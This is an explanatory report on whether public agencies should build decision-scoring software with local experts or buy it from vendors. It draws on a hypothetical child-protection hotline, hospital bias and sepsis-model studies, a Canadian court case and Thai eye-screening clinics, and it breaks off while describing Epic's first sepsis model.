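# Developing decision software with local experts, and the risks of buying it off the shelf

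## What does it mean to build a decision system with an agency, or to buy one?

A decision system is software that makes decisions about people, or helps staff make them, by scoring, ranking, sorting or recommending. Public agencies use decision systems to choose which benefit claims to investigate, which patients to treat first and which defendants to hold before trial. An agency can develop such a system with its own staff and local experts, meaning people who know the profession, the region and the workplace where the software will run. It can also buy one ready-made from a vendor, a company that makes or sells decision systems, sometimes to hundreds of customers. The two routes differ in who decides what the software should predict, which records it should use and how many mistakes of each kind are acceptable, though the resulting software can look much the same.

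Decision software need not be advanced or make the final decision. In *AI and Procurement*, Sloane, Chowdhury and colleagues (2021) include systems that only analyse the data and leave that decision to a person. They also mention the "algorithm" that Stanford's medical school used to allocate COVID-19 vaccine doses, which was essentially a set of criteria people wrote by hand.

### From a phone call to a home visit

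A hypothetical county runs a child-protection hotline. Teachers, doctors and neighbours ring it to report worries about a child, and a call screener decides whether to send an investigator. The county wants software to help with that decision.

The developers start with several years of past calls and, for each child, any other records the county holds, such as earlier reports, court dates and benefit payments. Next they choose an outcome to predict. They want to predict harm, but no database records it, so they use an outcome the county does record, whether a court removed the child from home within two years of the call. They then fit a model, a formula that weights each item in the record so that past calls that ended in removal tend to score high. When a new call arrives, the software looks up the family's records, applies the formula and shows the screener a score from 1 to 100.

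A score has no effect until someone decides what should follow from it, so the county needs a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert or triggers an action. Suppose the threshold is 80, and a supervisor must review any decision not to investigate a call that scores 80 or more. A screener who sees an 86 weighs it against what the caller told her, then either sends an investigator or explains to the supervisor why the family should not be investigated.

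Other people might have made each of these choices differently. A removal reflects what judges and social workers did as well as what happened to the child. Benefit records cover families who claim benefits and contain little about those who don't. A threshold of 80 may suit a county with forty investigators but produce too many cases for one with ten.

### Counting the mistakes

Two years on, the county can check how the scores turned out. Here are 100 invented calls, ten of which ended in removal.

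| | Court removed the child | Court did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flagged the call | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| System did not flag it | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Prevalence is the share of cases in which the predicted outcome occurs, here 10%. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the system flagged, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the outcome that it left unflagged, here 72 out of 90, also 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the outcome occurs, here 8 out of 26, or only about 31%.

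The gap arises because the county has nine times as many non-cases as cases, so a fifth of the non-cases (18) outnumber four fifths of the cases (8). Positive predictive value therefore depends heavily on prevalence. In a county where only 5 calls in 100 end in removal, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 4 true cases and 19 false ones, for a positive predictive value of about 17%. Where 20 in 100 end in removal, it would be 50%. Accuracy does not show any of this. The system in the table classified 80 calls out of 100 correctly, whereas software that never flagged anybody would have classified 90 correctly.

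Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value all depend on where the county put its threshold. A lower threshold catches more true cases but also produces more false alerts. To judge the scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random true case above a random non-case. The 100 calls contain 10 × 90 = 900 pairs of one true case and one non-case. If the removed child had the higher score in 765 of them, the AUROC would be 0.85. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because the AUROC measures only ranking, a vendor who quotes nothing else has not told the county how many visits its investigators will make because of false alerts.

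Much of the published evidence on bought models comes from hospitals, where researchers have tested them most often. A figure from a hospital may not hold for a court or a welfare office, where the records, outcomes and staff are different.

The two kinds of mistake also affect different people. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a composite case built from fieldwork and student data at a public college in Ontario. An adviser works through a list of forty students whom a vendor's early warning system has flagged as at risk of dropping out. One is a nineteen-year-old flagged largely because of her postal code, her funding source and being the first in her family to attend college. She is managing well, and meeting her uses up a scarce slot. Meanwhile, an international student is struggling with coursework in his third language, but the model scores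 him as likely to succeed because international students in the historical data completed at high rates. The adviser does not learn of him until he fails to register for the winter term. In the table above, the first student would be one of the 18 and the international student one of the 2.

### Building, buying and the ground between

The county could develop its hotline score in-house, with its own analysts writing the software. Or it could choose collaborative development, in which a university team or a contractor makes the system together with hotline staff and local experts, who can change its purpose, data, design and use. If the staff can't change these things, they are only being shown someone else's product. Collaborative development can still involve paying a company. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office, GAO, reviews 13 purchases at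 four federal agencies. In one, the Department of Veterans Affairs wanted to find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey responses. The department looked at what was already available, then hired a single vendor to develop the capability. Federal guidance recommends such custom contracts where needs are specific and the agency will be closely involved in the work.

The county could instead buy a vendor's existing model and have the vendor retrain or adjust it with county records, which is called localisation. The weights in the formula would then reflect local families, but the vendor might well still choose the outcome that the model predicts.

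The off-the-shelf product, which the vendor sells in the same form to many customers, is at the far end. 18F's *Understanding and choosing a software solution*, a guide from a US government technology team, defines it in roughly those words. *Commercial Product and Service Definition*, from the US Defense Contract Management Agency (DCMA), gives the legal definition for federal buyers, which also requires that the item sell in substantial quantities on the commercial market and come to the government without modification.

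Real purchases don't always fit neatly into these four types. In *Federal Field Guide*, Jaquith, Rowland and colleagues argue that the choice between custom and off-the-shelf software is often a false one, because agencies buy the finished product and then pay developers to rewrite parts of it. They advise against this because the altered software is hard to maintain and can leave the agency in lock-in, where leaving a vendor costs so much that the agency keeps a product it would otherwise drop. In-house work can also be less independent than it sounds. At the Ontario college, staff data scientists built the predictive models on a commercial platform that selected the algorithm automatically. They told researchers that they had little view of how the platform worked and could not adjust the algorithm, so they could improve a model only by adding new data features. Some agencies also end up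 with AI they never set out to get. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the US government, acquired software for tracking building maintenance that came with a chatbot the agency had not required.

Whenever an agency pays an outsider, it goes through procurement, the process by which a public body chooses, contracts for and pays for goods and services. In the formal process Sloane and colleagues describe, the agency defines its need, invites proposals, collects bids, selects a vendor and negotiates a contract, which the vendor then carries out. They add that where public bodies are short of technical staff, vendors and consultants may define the need for them, or create the impression of a need that nobody had felt. The product may also have been designed for other users, since companies often design for one audience and later generalise to a broader one.

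### Settings and design

Even a product bought unchanged has options, and a sales demonstration can make them look like control over the product. 18F distinguishes configuration, which means changing the settings that come with the product, from customisation, in which a developer modifies its code. For example, deciding whether a field appears on a form is configuration.

The buyer of a decision system can change what happens to a score after the model produces it, but not how the model produces it. McConvey and colleagues describe this division for colleges that buy early warning systems. A college can move the threshold, adjust the scores and decide what advisers do with the resulting list. It cannot change the features the model uses, the vendor's definition of the outcome, the training data or the training objective, and contracts generally forbid customers to inspect or modify any of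 these. A college does control some of the data it feeds in, but because staff cannot inspect the model, they cannot predict how changing the inputs will affect the scores.

In the hotline case, the county could raise its threshold from 80 to 90 on its own authority, which would reduce the number of alerts but leave the ranking of families unchanged. If screeners came to believe that the model ranked families more by their contact with public services than by danger to the child, changing the threshold would not fix the problem. The county would need someone with access to the model's design.

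### How much do agencies buy?

US Senator Gary Peters said at a hearing on 14 September 2023 that over half of federal agencies' AI tools came from commercial vendors (*Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, 2023). The statement gives no more exact figure.

*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by Brookings, a Washington research institute, gives a newer count based on the inventories in which agencies list their own uses of AI. For 2025, 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses. Only about 1,600 of the entries include details of how the system was developed, and contractors worked on about 63% of those, alone or with in-house staff. Projects that agencies had not yet deployed were split roughly evenly between in-house and contracted work, but the contractors' share was 72% among those in full use. Brookings offers two possible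 explanations, and the inventories don't contain enough information to choose between them. Agencies may be doing more of their newer work themselves, or they may manage prototypes on their own but need vendors to put anything into service.

Canada looks different from the United States. Its first federal AI register, published in November 2025, shows whether the institution or a vendor built each system (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025). *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries and found that 43.3% were developed in-house, 38.1% by external vendors and 6.1% as open-source software. Timing may explain some of the difference, since 44% of the Canadian systems were still in development, and American agencies also do more of the work themselves at that stage.

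Local government probably buys more, because it has fewer people who could build. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers seven US cities, five of which could not develop their own AI. The sample leaned towards large cities.

These counts cover all kinds of AI, including office chatbots, and decision systems are only part of the total. A contractor's involvement also doesn't make a system an off-the-shelf product, as the veterans' survey project shows. Still, US federal policy now favours buying off the shelf. GAO reports that executive orders of March and April 2025 directed agencies to obtain commercially available products and services as far as practicable.

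### The experts in question

Three kinds of local expert matter to a decision system. A professional expert, such as a nurse, social worker or judge, is trained in the work that the system affects. A regional expert knows the population, law, services and records of the area where the system will run. A site-specific expert knows how one office, court or ward works, including its routines, its equipment and how its staff enter data. One person can be all three; a screener who has worked on the same hotline for twenty years probably has all three kinds of expertise.

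Technical specialists are another group, although American procurement officials often call them subject matter experts. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed on the point complained of too little access to such experts, by which they meant people like data scientists and software engineers.

In October 2022, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, an early official call to bring in both sorts of knowledge. The white paper's opening disclaimer describes it as "non-binding" and not a statement of US government policy, so agencies had no duty to comply. It applies to software that makes or aids decisions and could meaningfully affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services, a description that fits the hotline score.

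In the passage on consultation, the office asks developers to consult the public, especially affected communities, and to include "subject matter, sector-specific, and context-specific experts" as well as specialists in civil rights, civil liberties and privacy. The document's list of key terms has no entry for any of the three phrases. "Sector-specific" comes close to the professional expert, and "context-specific" plausibly covers both the regional and the site-specific expert, but this is an interpretation, as the office did not explain the terms.

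The passage applies to buyers as well as builders, since the office listed acquisition among the phases that call for consultation, along with design, implementation, deployment and maintenance. It emphasized consultation before a system is introduced, but allowed that consultation on law enforcement and national security systems might have to be confidential or limited. It also wanted systems tested in conditions as close as possible to those of actual use, and warned that each new deployment might require new tests. Under that advice, a county that bought its hotline score from a vendor with fifty satisfied customers would still consult its own screeners, test the product under its own conditions, and keep open the possibility of not using it.

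## What do professional, regional and site-specific experts know?

A county that wants to consult people about its hotline score has to decide whom to ask about what. A family-court judge can explain what leads to a removal order but has probably never seen the form that screeners fill in. The screeners know the form but may not know whether state law lets the county use benefit records for the score. Designing almost any decision system involves six decisions, and different people can correct each one.

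| Design decision | Question for the hotline | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome to predict | Is removal by a court a good measure of danger to a child? | Professional experts |
| Meaning of a recorded field | Does "no earlier reports" mean a quiet history, or a family that moved here last year? | Regional and site-specific experts |
| Population and law | Do the past calls include enough families like the ones the system will score? May the county use their benefit records? | Regional experts |
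| Threshold | How many visits can the investigators make, and how much worse is a missed child than a needless visit? | Site-specific and professional experts |
| Display | Should the screener see the score before or after she writes down her own view? | Site-specific experts |
| Action that follows | What can the office do for a family that scores 86, apart from investigating it? | Professional and site-specific experts |

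A data field can mislead anyone who doesn't know how its values are recorded. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to judge how safely its staff drove. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and some wrongly lost a bonus. Any of the drivers could have explained that other motorists were sometimes at fault for the recorded events.

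### Predicting cost or predicting illness

Choosing the wrong outcome to predict can do more damage than misreading a field, and the best-documented case comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied commercial software that health systems used to pick patients for care management, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million Americans a year. At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for the programme and prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

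The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. Predicting cost seemed reasonable because insurance claims record it neatly and sicker people generally cost more.

The researchers had scores and medical records from 2013 to 2015 for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. They counted each person's active chronic illnesses and compared people with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 illnesses on average and White patients 3.8. The model did not use race, and its cost predictions were about right for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses, so a model that predicted cost accurately would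 underestimate how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. The researchers attributed the difference in cost to barriers such as transport and time off work, to distrust of the health system, and to how doctors treat Black patients.

To see how much this mattered, they simulated a fairer list by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients in the group that the system picked automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

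They also trained three new models on the same data, changing only the outcome each one predicted. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
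| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A statistician could defend any of these outcomes, so choosing between them requires knowing what the programme is for. A care-management nurse has an advantage over a data scientist here. The programmes mostly work by preventing the sudden crises that put people in hospital, which is a reason to predict flare-ups or avoidable emergencies. Obermeyer and colleagues write that making new outcome measures takes "deep understanding of the domain".

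The researchers found the error using linked claims and medical records, so the study does not prove that asking a few nurses would have caught it. Predicting cost was also standard across the industry, and non-profit hospitals and government agencies built similar models, presumably with doctors close at hand. The case does show that the error was fixable once somebody looked. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. The researchers suggested keeping the rest of the model and replacing cost with an index that combined health and cost. By the manufacturer's measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores under the original model, and the new index cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

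### Scores for people the developers did not study

Jeffrey Ewert, who is serving two life sentences in federal prison, is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples. He challenged five psychological and actuarial tools that the Correctional Service of Canada used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. These were rating scales and checklists, not modern AI, but staff used the results much as a screener uses a hotline score. They treated them as one factor when setting his security level, refusing him escorted absences and deciding whether to recommend parole.

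Ewert complained that the developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people, and that no research confirmed they worked for Indigenous prisoners. His expert witness, the psychologist Stephen Hart, explained that a test can become less reliable or less valid when the person taking it comes from a different culture. Hart thought it more likely than not that this affected the five tools, but he could not say whether the effect was slight or severe. Several kinds of analysis could have ruled out the problem, but nobody had completed any of them for these tools. Hart discounted one 2013 study that supported the psychopathy checklist, partly because its sample was small.

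The prison service had known of the concern since 2000 but had not researched it. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled seven to two that this breached the service's statutory duty to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate.

The Supreme Court of Canada did not find that the tools were biased. Ewert's constitutional claims failed, in part because he had no evidence that the tools overstated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners. The Federal Court of Appeal had rejected his statutory claim because he hadn't shown that the tools gave, or were likely to give, false results. The Supreme Court majority disagreed, holding that an agency must check a tool it uses when there are credible, long-standing doubts about it and the research is feasible. The two dissenting judges thought the service only had to record the test scores correctly.

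The missing knowledge concerned a population spread across a whole country's prisons, so "regional" is a slightly awkward word for it, but it is the kind of knowledge a regional expert brings. Someone who knew who was in those prisons and what the statute required could have named the group missing from the development data and asked for a study. The tools already drew on expertise in psychology, which did not fill that gap. A regional expert could not have filled it from experience alone either, because Hart, who knew these instruments well, could not estimate the size of the bias without data.

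### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Even software built with local data can miss problems that only people on site would notice. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught early. Thailand had around 4.5 million patients to screen and about 200 retinal specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could detect signs of retinal damage with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

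Researchers had even tested such a system on Thai patients. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) used 25,326 images from the national screening programme, all of them clear enough to grade. The test therefore could not show how often clinics produce images that are too poor for the software to assess.

*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) is a field study of the system in use. The lead author, a user experience researcher at Google, writes in a company post that over eight months the team regularly visited 11 clinics in two provinces, watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them (Beede, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, 2020). The developers had set the software to reject images below a certain quality, to protect its accuracy. The nurses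 were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse could see no sign of disease. The system also had to upload every image, and several clinics had slow internet. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

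The problems came from the image-quality threshold and the rule for handling rejected images, not from how the model read clear images of the retina. The team changed the rule so that an eye specialist reviewed each ungradable image with the patient's records before anyone decided on a referral. This spared some people an unnecessary journey.

The interviews also showed how staff might use a result on the screen. Most nurses told Beede and colleagues that they could tell whether a retina looked abnormal but not how severe the disease was. One said, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it." A display that gave the severity would help her more than one that said only "normal" or "abnormal". Other nurses hoped to show the results to doctors who dismissed their readings. A designer who assumed nurses would simply follow the machine's advice would have missed both uses.

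Google's own staff did this research to improve the company's product, and they published findings that must have been unwelcome to Google, which makes the findings easier to believe. Google has since licensed the model to partners in Thailand and India, and says it has been used for more than 600,000 screenings so far.

### Frontline staff in recent research

The hospital and clinic studies examined an earlier generation of AI, but newer research in social services has found the same difficulties. *Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* (2025), a paper on preventing drug overdoses, reviews studies of child-welfare agencies that used scores much like the hotline's. The scores predicted whether a child would be removed from home, which was not what staff meant by risk. The workers knew this and made allowances for it. That is somewhat reassuring, but it means staff had to reinterpret the software's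 output themselves.

The same review notes that decision tools in homeless services and unemployment support tend to treat the caseworker's job as accepting some people and turning others away. Caseworkers also argue on their clients' behalf and match people with services, and a ranked list helps little with either. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study of Canadian child welfare, takes up other researchers' call to stop concentrating on prediction and use public data to support what workers do next. For the hotline, that might mean software that gathers a family's scattered records before a visit and produces no score. A county that asks its screeners only where to set the threshold is unlikely to hear that suggestion.

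Whom an agency consults will also affect what it hears. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), a survey of public workers in several countries, found that 75% of those who used generative AI were optimistic about AI in their field, compared with under 40% of those who did not. Using it may have made people more optimistic, or optimists may have been quicker to try it, and the data can't show which. Staff in social welfare and housing used it less than others and worried most about bias. The survey recruited online, so it may over-represent people comfortable with digital tools, and it covers chatbots more than scoring systems. Even so, a county that drew its consultation panel from enthusiastic volunteers would probably hear a more optimistic view than its social workers hold as a group.

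### How developers gather this knowledge

Interviews are quick, but people leave out what they have stopped noticing. A nurse who has worked in a dim room for ten years may not mention the light. Observation can reveal these details, which is why the Thai team did both, but its main drawback is the time it takes. At the hotline, an analyst could sit beside screeners for several shifts and note when they skip a field, guess at one, or write the important part in the free-text box.

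*The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* reports from earlier research that caseworkers' free-text notes often hold context that the coded fields lack. An analyst might pull a hundred closed calls, including some where the score and the screener's decision differed, hide what happened afterwards, and ask experienced staff to judge each one from the file. When their judgment differs from the model's score, the analyst asks what they saw. The answer will sometimes be a fact the model lacks and sometimes a hunch that the later record does not support.

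Defining an outcome takes a different sort of meeting, because people have to argue about purposes. *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems* (2026) describes three workshops for nine employees from five departments of Kiva, a lending organisation outside government. Each workshop had two one-hour sessions. The organisers wanted to bring together people who understood fairness from the side of borrowers, lenders and local lending partners, but work schedules sometimes prevented this. A public agency that frees its staff for an hour at a time should expect the same difficulty.

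The last step is a trial, ideally one in which the software can't yet hurt anybody. Google Research's *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* describes running an AI system at 12 breast-screening sites in London without letting it affect care. The researchers tracked the share of women the system would have called back for more tests, and adjusted its threshold to suit local conditions. The county could similarly score live calls for a few months, hide the scores from screeners, and then go through the flagged cases with them. A hidden trial won't show how staff react to the scores, so there has to be a second stage in which screeners see them and somebody checks the results.

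### Experts and the people a system scores

An expert on prisons and a prisoner know different things. Ewert challenged the prison service's psychological tests for eighteen years because he was living with the results (Matychuk, *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*). He was not a specialist in psychological testing, so he needed Hart to explain to a court how the tests might fail. But his claim did not depend on knowing more than the service, which owed him accurate information whether or not he could say what was wrong with the tests.

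An agency has two reasons to consult the people it scores. They can describe consequences that staff see only in part, such as what it costs to lose a day's work for an unnecessary appointment, or how an investigator's visit affects a family that has done nothing wrong. They also have a stake in the decision, which entitles them to be heard even if they have no new facts to offer.

Researchers often rely on people who speak for an affected group instead of its members. The Kiva staff spoke for borrowers and lenders, though some worked at a distance from the people they represented. *A System of Care, Not Control* (2026) reports work with guardians ad litem, adults whom courts appoint to represent a child's interests, on online safety for young people in care. This approach can be reasonable when the people concerned are children or hard to reach. But if a hotline screener is asked to imagine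 a parent's view, the county should record the answer as the screener's opinion.

### Three objections

Statistical models often predict better than experienced professionals, which seems to be a reason to limit professionals' involvement. The Thai programme provides good evidence that models can do better. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system caught 91.4% of cases of sight-threatening disease, while retina specialists who checked the same images caught 84.8%, with almost identical specificity (95.4% and 95.5%). American doctors also did little to correct the cost-based algorithm. Patients in the care programme were 19.2% Black, and Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that enrolling people at random within each score band would have made the share 18.3%, a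 difference that was not statistically significant. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have made it 29.2%.

This is a strong case against relying on staff to repair a bad score one patient at a time, but it doesn't apply to the decisions in the table at the start. Training a model on cost data can't reveal that cost was the wrong thing to predict. In the Thai trial, a panel of retina specialists agreed on the standard against which both the system and the individual specialists were measured, so expert judgement had already settled what counted as a correct answer. It is sensible to let experts shape the question and the data, and to test any claim they make about who will turn out to be high-risk.

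Experts also disagree, and some defend the way they already work. In Ewert's case, a second psychologist, Marnie Rice, testified for the government that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias, but the trial judge gave her evidence little weight. Huang (2020), in *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment*, notes that medical experts can differ markedly when they assess the same image.

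An agency can at least measure the disagreement. Suppose two screeners reread 100 closed calls and each would investigate 30. They agree to investigate 20 and leave 60 alone, so they agree on 80% of the calls. Two people picking 30 calls each at random would agree on about 58, because 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible. Here it is (80 − 58) / (100 − 58), or roughly half. The 20 calls on which the screeners split are the ones worth discussing, and Huang used similar recorded discussions, in which experts settled difficult images, to train less specialised staff. Some splits will come from a missing fact and others from different views of how much risk to tolerate. A manager or an elected official should settle the differences over risk openly. If the agency skips this step and trains a model on one screener's decisions,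 it adopts her view without knowing that her colleague disagreed.

Self-interest is harder to deal with. Staff may reject a good tool because it threatens their discretion, or praise a poor one because it saves them work. It helps to ask several groups and to check what they say against the records. Excluding the staff wouldn't remove the problem, since vendors and managers have interests too.

The strongest objection is that consultation can be for show. In Ewert's case, a promise to consult experts protected the prison service's assessment tools from scrutiny for years. When he first complained, the service said it would get an opinion from an independent outside body but never did, according to the Yellowhead Institute's *Ewert v Canada*. In 2005 the service closed his complaint and told him it would review the tools. A judge relied on that review in dismissing his case in 2007, as did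 an appeal court in upholding the ruling in 2008, although the service had never completed the research.

*Static Algorithm, Evolving Epidemic* points out that much of the research on frontline staff has studied them only after a tool was in use. By then, the tool's outcome and data are hard to change. *A System of Care, Not Control* cites work by Saxena and Guha, who tried to improve public-sector algorithms through participatory design but found it difficult to incorporate what people told them into the algorithm's decision process.

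The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked developers to document the concerns people raise and to reconsider the system in light of them. A written record lets an outsider compare each concern with what the agency did about it. The Thai fieldwork does fairly well by this standard, because nurses' complaints about rejected images led to a specific change in the referral rule. Changing the model to handle imperfect images better was up to Google, and was still only a possibility when *MIT Technology Review* reported on the study.

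## Why does a model that works in one place do worse in another?

Google's eye-screening software graded clear images accurately, but Thai nurses working in dim rooms could not always take clear images. Other decision systems can also do worse in a new place. Developers fit a model to records that staff in one place made about local people under local rules, and its accuracy depends on the people, staff and rules staying much the same. If these differ in the next county or hospital, the software may be less accurate, even though it will still produce scores from 1 to 100 that look just like the old ones.

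Most measurements of this problem come from hospitals, and many concern a single product, a sepsis model from the American company Epic. (Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs.)

### Different people

An agency's case mix is the range of people it deals with. Ranking people by risk is easier when they differ a lot. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that predicted risks bunch together when patients are alike, so the AUROC, a measure of how well the model ranks them, falls.

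A model's performance can vary even within a single organisation. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the current version of Epic's model at Mass General Brigham, a health system based in Boston. For sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Emergency departments see people with sprained wrists as well as people close to death, whereas many intensive care patients already have the abnormal readings that raise a sepsis score. A vendor could accurately report results from emergency departments and still disappoint customers who use the product in intensive care.

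Differences in case mix, meaning the kinds of patients in each dataset, rarely explain the whole loss. Van Calster and colleagues describe a test of 104 models for heart and circulatory disease, whose median AUROC was 0.76 on the developers' own data and 0.64 on other data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so those differences account for about a third of the drop. Even that share may be high, because the new data came from clinical trials, which tend to recruit patients who are similar to one another.

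It is also hard to predict where a model will work well. Epic's sepsis model has tended to do worse in hospitals with sicker patients. But in tests of models for diagnosing ovarian cancer, AUROCs were higher at specialist cancer centres, where 26% of the tumours were malignant, than at other hospitals, where 10% were. The AUROCs ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the other hospitals.

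### Fewer true cases

As in the hotline example, alerts are correct less often where the outcome is rarer. Suppose two hospitals each use a sepsis model with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88 on 10,000 patients. In one hospital 7.1% of patients develop sepsis, and in the other 2.2%.

| | Prevalence 7.1% | Prevalence 2.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 710 | 220 |
| True alerts (60% of them) | 426 | 132 |
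| Patients without sepsis | 9,290 | 9,780 |
| False alerts (12% of them) | 1,115 | 1,174 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 28% | 10% |

The last row is the positive predictive value, and the general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Nurses at the first hospital answer three or four alerts for each case of sepsis they find, while nurses at the second answer ten.

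Holding specificity fixed is a simplification. The two prevalences come from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which tested Epic's software at health systems in Oregon and Ohio. At the Ohio system, which had the lower prevalence, specificity was 0.96 and 20% of alerts were right. Patients without sepsis there were probably less ill on average, and so easier to tell apart from those who had it. This partly offset the low prevalence, which still reduced the share of alerts that were right.

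A change in prevalence can also make the predicted risks wrong without affecting how well the model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of EuroSCORE, a model that predicts whether a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. In Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 it predicted 7.6%, and only 2.8% died. The AUROC showed no steady decline over those years, so checking it alone would not have revealed the problem. The hospitals were still using the same model, but surgery and the patients had changed.

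### Different records

Two places may record the same fact differently. In a study of 2,407 patients with ovarian tumours, the share recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from about 0 to 20% depending on which clinician examined them. A follow-up survey found that some clinicians asked more thoroughly than others, and that they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy. A model fitted to those records would treat differences in how clinicians asked about and recorded therapy as real differences between patients.

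A model can also rely on clues that exist only where its developers collected their data. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for detecting hip fractures in X-rays that had an AUROC of 0.78. When the researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight for height, recent falls and pain, the AUROC dropped to 0.67. When they also matched patients by scanner and by how urgently the doctor had ordered the X-ray, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than guessing. Much of the model's success had apparently come from the circumstances of the X-ray, and differences between scanners would not help it at a hospital that has only one.

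A model can do worse at another hospital even when it uses only measurements that both hospitals take. *When Validation Fails* (2025) reports on a model that predicted blood pressure from health records. Its R², the share of variation that a model explains, was 0.248 at the original institution but −0.115 at another, even though the researchers had restricted the model to the 16 inputs that both recorded. A negative R² means that predicting the average for everybody would have worked better. Laboratory results were strong predictors at the original institution but transferred poorly.

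Measuring more carefully can also make a clinic's predictions less accurate, if the weights in the formula suit hurried readings.

Places also record the outcome differently. Across 27 studies of models for delirium, researchers identified delirium in many ways, from a ward nurse's observation to a later review of the patient's chart, and checked for it at different intervals. As a result, the reported rates differed widely. On the hotline, if a court sends a child to live with a grandmother, one county might count that as a removal and another might not. A model could then look worse in the second county only because staff there counted removals differently.

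### Different responses

Many medical records, like removals on the hotline, partly reflect what staff did. *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning* (Futoma, Simons and colleagues, 2020) describes two imaginary hospitals. Hospital A builds a model that predicts which patients will catch a contagious bowel infection, and it helps staff prevent outbreaks. Hospital B adopts the model and gets poor results. Investigators find that hospital A has a programme to control the use of antibiotics and hospital B doesn't. Nobody had entered the programme into the model, but it had affected all the data.

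The same researchers point out that many deaths in intensive care follow a decision to stop treatment. A model that predicts those deaths is partly predicting what doctors and families will decide, and those decisions will differ between hospitals even when the patients are equally ill.

Staff also respond to the scores. If a high hotline score leads to a visit that helps a family stay together, fewer high-scoring calls will end in removal, and the scores will seem too high. Retraining the model on those later records could then lower the scores of the families the visits helped. A county with no services to offer such families wouldn't see this drop in removals.

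### Epic's first sepsis model

Epic sells electronic record systems to many American hospitals. In 2018 it released version 1 of its sepsis model, which gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 and updated it every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, all with the same fixed weights. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports Epic's own accuracy figures, an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 based on three sites.

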